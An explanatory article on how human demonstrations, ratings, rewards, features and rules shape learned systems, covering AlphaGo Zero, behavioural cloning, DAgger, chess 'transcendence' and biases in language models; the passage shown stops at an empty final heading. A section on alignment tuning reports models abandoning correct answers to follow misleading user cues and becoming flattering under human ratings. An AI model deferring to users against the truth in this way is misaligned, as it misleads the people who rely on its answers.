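# Learning from human examples and learning from scratch: what human knowledge constrains in a machine, and what is lost without it

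## How human knowledge enters a learned system

Machine learning programs acquire skills mainly by copying people who have them, or by practising against some measure of success and keeping what works. Most modern systems combine the two. Researchers disagree about how much copying is necessary, and about what a system gains or loses without it.

The board game Go illustrates the disagreement most plainly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. People have played Go for thousands of years and have recorded many games. A programmer can train a Go program on those records, so that it starts with roughly the habits of a strong human player, or let it learn only by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. The AI laboratory DeepMind took the first approach with AlphaGo, which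 beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the second with AlphaGo Zero a year later.

A program trained on human games learns the standard openings and which moves are worth considering, along with whatever the experts of the time got wrong. With self-play, the program gets none of this and has to develop its own openings and judgment of moves. But people still write the rules, decide how the board is represented to the program, and define what counts as winning.

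### Terms

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose actions. In each situation, it gives every available action a probability. In the starting position, a chess policy might give 0.4 to moving the king's pawn two squares and 0.35 to moving the queen's pawn two squares, and spread the remaining 0.25 over the other eighteen legal moves.

A *reward* is a number that the system receives and that training tries to increase. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

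A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a situation, which serves as a training example. One move from a tournament game, stored with the position in which the player made it, is a demonstration. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict and reproduce demonstrated actions, and its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the post that presented the program to the public, DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks on 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, against a previous record of 44. (Experts differ among themselves in the same position, so no policy could have come near 100.)

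*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to raise a reward. For example, a program might try an odd opening, lose most of the games and then play that opening less often. AlphaGo's makers used reinforcement learning after the imitation phase because they wanted the program to beat the best players, not just mimic them. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the other players are copies of the learner. In AlphaZero's training games, the latest version of one network guided the moves of both sides. *Learning from scratch* means training that starts from random behaviour and uses no demonstrations, although people may still supply the rules, the simulator and the reward.

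A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the first half of a recipe, it continues with plausible further steps. Training a base model is imitation learning on an enormous scale. Human text serves as the demonstration, as the Go records did, and the action is choosing the next word or piece of a word.

### Five routes for human knowledge

Human knowledge enters a learned system most obviously through demonstrations. They record what people did, move by move, whether or not anybody can explain why.

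People can also judge what the machine does. With *human ratings*, a person assesses one of the system's outputs or compares two, and training favours what raters prefer. Much of the later training of chat assistants works like this. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that the rater usually judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If a strategy is better than the rater realises, it gets a poor mark and the system never adopts it. They contrast an expert who assesses a cake recipe on paper with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. Both are human judgements, but the eater's report is based on an outcome, so Silver and Sutton count it as part of the system's experience. In a footnote they concede that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part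 of that experience.

A *hand-written reward* contains human knowledge of what the task is. In chess the rules define a win, so the designer has little to decide, but Silver and colleagues still had to choose how to score games that went on too long. They counted them as draws. Outside games the designer has far more to decide. Silver and Sutton imagine a fitness assistant whose reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Somebody, or some other learned system, has to select and weight those quantities, and the result may differ from what the user wanted. Researchers call a training reward that departs from its designers' intention a *proxy reward*.

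*Input features* determine what information a system receives. Traditional chess programs describe a position by quantities that strong players consider important, such as pawn structure and king safety, and add these up with suitable weights. The program Meep, which Silver and colleagues describe among AlphaZero's predecessors, started with random weights, learned by self-play, and beat international masters in 13 out of 15 games. It did not train on human games, but people had chosen all the concepts it used to describe the board. AlphaZero received much rawer input, a stack of grids marking where each type of piece stands. A chess position still required 119 grids, compared with 17 for Go, because the designers encoded castling, the different kinds of pieces and a rule about repeated positions.

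Finally, human knowledge can enter through the *rules or the simulator*. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, and used them to work out which position follows from a move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Its designers also set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so it never had to learn which moves were legal. Later versions learned "without even knowing the rules", according to an interview in Communications of the ACM with David Silver, who led the work. But the software that runs such a program's practice games still enforces rules that people wrote. A simulator can also bring in human demonstrations, for example if a driving simulator fills its roads with cars that replay recorded human traffic.

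When researchers describe a system as trained "without human data", they usually mean that it used no demonstrations or ratings, which are records of many particular people acting or judging. Human knowledge normally still enters through the reward, the features and the rules, which are design decisions that a few engineers make once. AlphaZero was trained this way. Silver and colleagues call its learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but the same paper lists the domain knowledge they gave it: a network shaped to fit the board, the rules, the encoding of positions and moves, the typical number of legal moves, and the cut-off for long games. With language models, the phrase can rule out even less. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to reason by trial and error without worked examples, but it began as a base model trained on human text.

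The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the blank-slate language misleading. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that what any mind or machine can do depends on its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind's board-game programs had much more, and some of it falls outside the five routes above because it belongs to the design of the learner. Programmers built in tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through moves and replies. They also chose network layers that recognise a pattern of stones wherever it occurs on the board. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to blank. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search.

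Marcus also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and failed, and that the extra structure therefore explains part of the later success. Nobody reported such an experiment, so this inference rests on a guess. There is also some evidence that not all of the built-in structure mattered. Silver and colleagues used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration. When they replaced their structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a flat list, the program trained a little more slowly but became almost as strong. However, they did not test a version without the tree search or the pattern-recognising layers, which Marcus emphasises most. He seems right on the narrower point that playing without human examples is a smaller achievement than playing without human knowledge.

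### Measuring distance from human behaviour

Between copying people and ignoring them there is a middle course. A system can learn by trial and error and pay a penalty for straying from what people do. For this its designers need a measure of distance between two policies, and the usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Let τ be a model of human behaviour in some situation and π the learner's policy in the same situation. Then

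KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all available actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms, counting each action as often as π chooses it. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose there are two possible moves, and that people choose the usual one nine times in ten, so that τ = (0.9, 0.1). The learner tosses a coin: π = (0.5, 0.5). Then

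KL(π‖τ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If one swaps the two policies, the same pair gives a different number:

KL(τ‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The two differ because KL(π‖τ) averages over what the learner does, while KL(τ‖π) averages over what people do. If people never play the unusual move, so that τ = (1, 0), and the learner still picks each move half the time, KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the learner sometimes plays a move to which the human model gives zero probability. KL(τ‖π) is only 0.69. If people again play the usual move nine times in ten and the learner always plays it, so that π = (1, 0), KL(π‖τ) is only about 0.11, but KL(τ‖π) is infinite because people sometimes play a move that the learner never plays.

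KL(π‖τ) heavily penalises a learner for doing what people never do, but only lightly for dropping part of the human repertoire. KL(τ‖π) heavily penalises it for never doing something people do, but less for adding other behaviour. Behavioural cloning in effect minimises KL(τ‖π), since a policy that predicts human moves well must leave some probability on everything people are seen to do, including their occasional blunders. Reinforcement learning with a penalty normally uses KL(π‖τ), and the fixed human-like policy τ is then called the *anchor policy*. Both formulas contain only probabilities, with no term for whether an action was a good idea.

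### Two claims

Two claims about human examples run through the research, and people who hold one often neglect the other.

The limit claim holds that human examples confine a system to human errors and assumptions. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the new program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Silver and Sutton apply the claim to reasoning in general. They suggest that a machine trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these stages by experiment, which a system that only imitates does not do. However, Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation *in isolation* is unlikely to go beyond people in many important fields. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving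 program AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more.

Investors are also funding work based on the claim that human knowledge limits what machines can learn. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build machines that can do this. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Neither Silver's view nor the investment is evidence that the claim is true, and Silver has a stake in the answer because he leads the company.

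According to the guidance claim, human examples supply information that a reward does not contain. If a driving system is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly and without a collision, driving on the left can earn as much reward as driving on the right, provided everyone else does the same. The choice of side is a *convention*, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and a learner that practised only with copies of itself could settle on either side. It would learn which side the local people use from a single afternoon of recorded traffic. Similarly, if a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, its reward has no term for flower beds, but the recorded routes of human couriers go round them. Silver and Sutton accept a version of the guidance claim when they admit that human data gave language models a breadth of competence that earlier systems, trained in simulators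 with clear rewards, did not reach.

An expert's bad habit and a driver's sensible custom both appear in the data as things people regularly do, so a policy trained to match the data learns both. Separating them requires an independent test of which regularities are mistakes. In Go, the result of the game provides that test. A habit that loses games is a mistake however traditional it is, and a program that wins with strange moves has still won. Such a test is harder to find in traffic, because whether a manoeuvre is safe depends partly on what other drivers expect.

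## What imitation copies from people

Behavioural cloning judges a policy only by how well it predicts what people did, mistakes included.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

Suppose a company wants a car to steer by copying a driver. It records the view through the windscreen and the position of the steering wheel ten times a second, so an hour of driving yields 36,000 demonstrations.

Call the situations s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and the driver's actions in them a₁ to a_N. The policy π is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so as to make the following loss as small as possible:

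L(π) = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

This is the average *negative log-likelihood* of the human actions. If the network gave probability 0.9 to what the driver did, that example has a loss of 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so the examples that raise the average most are those where the network gave the driver's action a very low probability.

Where people are inconsistent, the loss cannot fall to zero. If players choose the usual move nine times in ten, a perfect copy gives it probability 0.9 and still has an average loss of 0.33. A coin-toss policy has a loss of 0.69. The gap of 0.37 is the KL(τ‖π) worked out earlier for the same two policies.

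After training, somebody still has to choose the *temperature*, a setting that controls how the program turns probabilities into actions. This choice determines whether the program can beat the people it copies. At temperature 1, the program draws actions in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, so that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near temperature 0, it almost always takes the most probable action.

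### How small errors compound

The loss averages over situations the demonstrator was in. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next. A careful driver never drifts onto the verge, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back onto the road. If the policy drifts there, it has to act on an image unlike any in its training data, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

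Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds, the first of which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the copy acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then for plain cloning

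J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. T is squared because ε is an average over all the steps, and the errors may all fall on the first one. In that case the copy goes wrong at the start with probability 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it never recovers, it incurs the cost of all 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the figure is about 5. Ross and colleagues point to constructed examples in which the cost does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

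Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns from the record. Then the policy performs the task, and the expert marks each situation it got into with the action that the expert would have taken there. The program adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The bound becomes

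J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is roughly the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When a mistake spoils only one step, u = 1 and the middle term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for cloning. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the term returns to 10. An ε of 0.001 is also harder to reach than before, because the learner's situations include difficult ones.

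Ross and colleagues tested plain cloning and DAgger on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of standing right next to one.

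*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can do better than the T² analysis suggests. The paper bounds the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the average error per step, and the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the network can represent that expert, and that the copy uses one policy for all the steps. For an expert who varies, as people do, the paper proves that growth with T² is unavoidable in general, though not when mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense.

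Imitation may work less well for robots, whose actions can be continuous quantities such as forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. With discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, the growth is at most polynomial. Foster and colleagues found no growth in error in a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, which is consistent with the proof because the proof concerns the worst case. The 2025 paper also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem. A driver who sometimes wobbles and corrects may therefore be a better teacher for a machine than one who always stays in the middle of the lane.

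### Whether people set a ceiling

In games that require planning, a program that imitates people usually plays worse than they do, as one would expect if it strays from their play and cannot get back. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess programs that predict human moves without looking ahead. Each version learned from roughly ten million games between players in one narrow band of ratings. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is rated hundreds of points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to look ahead either. Go programs that only imitate have not got beyond the middle expert ranks on online servers, although they learned from masters' games.

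A strong player calculates before moving, but the game record contains only the move. Jacob and colleagues partly made up for this by adding a short tree search to Maia. The search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent in the version for players rated 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent in the version for players rated 1100, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply. With some search settings, Maia won more than 90 per cent of games against the network without search and still predicted human moves better. So the network without search fell short of the players it imitated partly because its imitation was incomplete.

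But the weakest Maia versions, at low temperature, seem to play better than the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out to produce this effect. They took about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and made three training sets by removing games with players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a language model of 50 million parameters on each set to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength, and scored a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

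At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At temperature 1, neither exceeded the highest rating in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues prove why the temperature matters. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the average of its demonstrators' probabilities. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. If it takes the most probable move instead, its choice is in effect the result of a vote among the demonstrators.

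Imitation can average out people's individual mistakes while keeping the ones they share. Suppose three demonstrators each choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

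A vote can also make a model less accurate. Suppose 20 per cent of people know the answer to a question, 30 per cent believe the same myth, and the rest guess many different answers. A model that samples from what people say is right one time in five, but at a temperature near zero it gives the myth almost every time, because the myth is the most common answer.

A language model can learn the right answer when only 20 per cent of its sources know it, if the others don't share the same false belief. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and had simulated experts write about it. Each expert knew a fifth of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact agreed on it while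 the others gave different wrong answers. The researchers made the errors independent by design, and they note that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can outperform the individuals it imitates, one that does not depend on their errors being independent. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so on a legal question most of the training text comes from people who know the answer. A model that copies the usual answer to each kind of question can then cover more fields than any single author. This works only if the people who write most about a topic are also the ones most often right about it. A model may also combine facts that no single author knew together. If one author writes which city a company has its head office in and another writes who runs that city, the model may be able to answer who runs the city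 where the company is based.

In the chess experiment, most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where players often blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model limited to 1500 failed because its players varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player lacks some of a 2000 player's understanding. They did find less variety in the stronger players' moves. But they compared only three data sets, and only positions common enough to count, mostly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

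Imitation limits what a model can do, but a model can still exceed every person in its data by making fewer mistakes or covering more subjects. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

### Biases in language models

Language models learn from text that contains many errors people share. TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022), an early test of whether models repeat such errors, consists of questions that many people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model that imitated these people faithfully would also answer wrongly.

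More recent work looks at *cognitive biases*, which are systematic departures from sound judgement. In the framing effect, people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate, although the two are the same. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 language models multiple-choice versions of 220 decision problems covering eight well-known biases. Across more than 2.8 million answers, the models' behaviour matched the bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. According to the summary in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), models built for step-by-step reasoning resisted framing better but showed no comparable gain on the other biases.

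Similar behaviour in people and models does not show that the cause is the same. *CogBias* (2026) cautions that the term "bias" describes model answers that look like human bias, and that patterns in training data produce these answers by a different process from human thought.

Finding out when models acquire such biases requires separating the stages of training. *Pretraining* on a large body of text produces the base model. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and in *instruction tuning* those examples pair a request with a good answer. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the two stages by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction set and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds because randomness in training also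 affects the results.

They then measured 32 biases in every model by comparing a neutral question with one that contained a biasing element. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74 per cent. Each model got a list of scores between −1 and 1. If the instruction data caused the biases, models that shared it should have similar scores, and if pretraining caused them, models with the same base should.

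The lists grouped more by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly items fall into groups, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared among models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

The result is weaker than the word "planted" implies. Silhouette scores run up to 1, so even the better grouping is loose. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from human writing. The base models also often showed almost no bias. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, whereas T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. The experiment directly showed only that the same kind of fine-tuning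 has different effects on different base models. Itzhak and colleagues reasonably infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which fine-tuning brings out.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the model Olmo-3-7B through every stage of its training. They asked it for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a preference deep if the same answer dominates both ways of asking. After instruction tuning, the model named the monarch in every direct trial and in 93 per cent of the scenarios. It also favoured the number 42 when asked directly, but gave it in only 13 per cent of the scenarios, so that preference is shallow.

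Between the base model and the end of training, the share of questions showing deep preferences rose from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent, while the share showing shallow ones rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. The deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the shallowest. The study supports the view that pretraining sets the more stable tendencies, and it shows that later training adds many others. It bears only indirectly on cognitive bias, because a preference for monarchs is not an error of judgement.

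Alignment tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, is the main source of one kind of error, in which a misleading cue leads a model to abandon a correct answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, some of them from TruthfulQA. The cues included user remarks, such as a stated belief that the answer is C, and wrong worked examples. The researchers counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after alignment tuning. In four of the five model families, the base model switched at most 4 per cent as often as the tuned model.

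The exception was Qwen, whose base model switched more often than its tuned version. Qwen's makers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, but they could not test it.

Human raters are a likely source of some of this deference. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such ratings sometimes made models more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. A model could pick up this bias from people's judgments even if it had no flattering writing to copy.

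The causal evidence for this account is weaker than it may seem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes earlier evidence as mostly observational, with no clean separation of causes. Gupta and colleagues compared only the base models with the finished assistants, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of human ratings from that of example answers. Later training is also not always harmful. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

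For the ratings stage, developers usually start from a base model and train a *reward model* to predict what raters would prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the reward model's leanings to that base model.

### Copying a correlate instead of the reason

A copy may also reproduce a person's action while responding to something other than what the person responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the car is not braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to predict braking from the pedestrian instead,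 and it drives well.

This failure is called *causal confusion*. The policy has learned to rely on something that accompanies the human action in the data but does not cause it. More demonstrations from the same driver do not help, because the light accompanies the brake in all of them. Testing how well the policy predicts actions in further recordings does not reveal the problem either.

If a driver starts or stops braking once in every 50 frames, the rule "do whatever the driver did in the last frame" predicts 98 per cent of the frames correctly. But a car driving itself by this rule repeats its own last action, so if it isn't braking at the start, it never brakes.

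To demonstrate the effect in controlled experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's observations in several standard tasks. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks without it, or never managed to. In Pong, these networks predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the others but scored fewer points.

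*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests were simplified, because the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves. However, de Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which nobody had added such a signal. One network received the car's recent path and the current view, and another received only the view. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, yet in the simulator it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The recent path is useful to a driver, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing.

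Finding the true causes of the expert's actions requires some form of experiment. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, each a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The program either tries subsets in the task and keeps those that earn a high reward, or asks the expert what to do in the situations where its predictions differ most between subsets. They report that the second method needs orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, which can also break the false link because it asks the expert about moments when the pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off.

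People can supply the missing information more directly. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator looked to steer the network towards what mattered. Asking people for judgements instead of demonstrations does not remove the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes three robot tasks in which a system learned a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of attempts. Even with large numbers of comparisons, the system failed to separate the causes of people's preferences from things that merely accompanied them.

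## Learning Go from the rules alone

The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had one network that proposed moves and another that estimated who would win. The move network learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. A tree search used both networks to look ahead, along with rollouts, which played positions out to the end with fast, crude moves to see who won. A larger version beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, no rollouts and only one network.

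### The training loop

The network receives the current position and the few before it. It produces a probability p(a) for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass) and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. Training starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a selective way of looking ahead. One search consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves and replies. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus,

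k · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the number of simulations that have already continued from this position, n(a) is how many of them took move a, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.05, and all of the first 100 simulations took A. The bonus for A is now k × 0.5 × 10/101, or about 0.05k, and the bonus for B is k × 0.05 × 10 = 0.5k. The search therefore tries B next unless A's average value is well ahead. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

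After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into probabilities q(a). If 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations began with the same move, that move gets a probability of 0.7. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random with probabilities q(a), so that the games differ. After that, it plays the move the search tried most often. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities before each search, so that every move has some chance of being tried.

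The program plays both sides to the end and scores the game. It stores every position together with the search probabilities q and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then changes the network so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network's value was 0.6 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search tried often. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the term is about 0.89. It would be 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly, and the difference of 0.09 is KL(q‖p). In the last term, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and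 c is a small constant (0.0001). This term keeps the numbers small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

The second term is the behavioural cloning loss, with the program's own search in place of the human expert. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but the search it imitates improves as the network does, which gives the network better moves to copy. The search also provides moves for positions that the program has reached, as the expert does in DAgger, so the training data include the consequences of the program's own mistakes.

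The loop depends on the search choosing better moves than the network does on its own. At the start the network has little to guide the search, but even random games have winners, and from many of them it can learn which positions tend to win. The search kept its advantage throughout training. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The fully trained network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and 5,185 with the search.

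### Comparisons with programs trained on human games

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match between them by 100 games to 0.

To see what human data contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online server for amateurs. The loss was the same except that q was 1 for the human's move and the term for the winner had much less weight. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

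The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it chose the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. According to the paper's text, it was also better at predicting who won these games, but the paper's table shows the opposite, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-taught one. I would put more weight on the table than on the text, although the discrepancy does not cast doubt on the playing strength.

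A program that had never seen a human game still agreed with professionals 49 per cent of the time, so much of what experts do in Go seems to follow from the game itself.

This comparison tests imitation alone against self-play alone. It leaves out a player that starts from human games and then practises against itself, which is how most people would use the data.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Changing from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these changes could account for most of the gap between AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, and the final AlphaGo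 Zero, rated 5,185.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. To play Master, DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play.

| Program | Start of training | Hand-made features and rollouts | Network | Elo |
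|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games | yes | two, older design | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | yes | two, older design | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | yes | one, residual | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | random | no | one, residual | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, about what its lead of 327 rating points predicts. The results establish that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games. Master learned from human games, but according to the paper's Methods section it also kept AlphaGo Lee's handmade features and rollouts, and any of these could have made it weaker. Silver and colleagues did not report a run in which only the starting data differed, so their results do not establish whether human games lower the strength a program finally reaches.

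### What the program found

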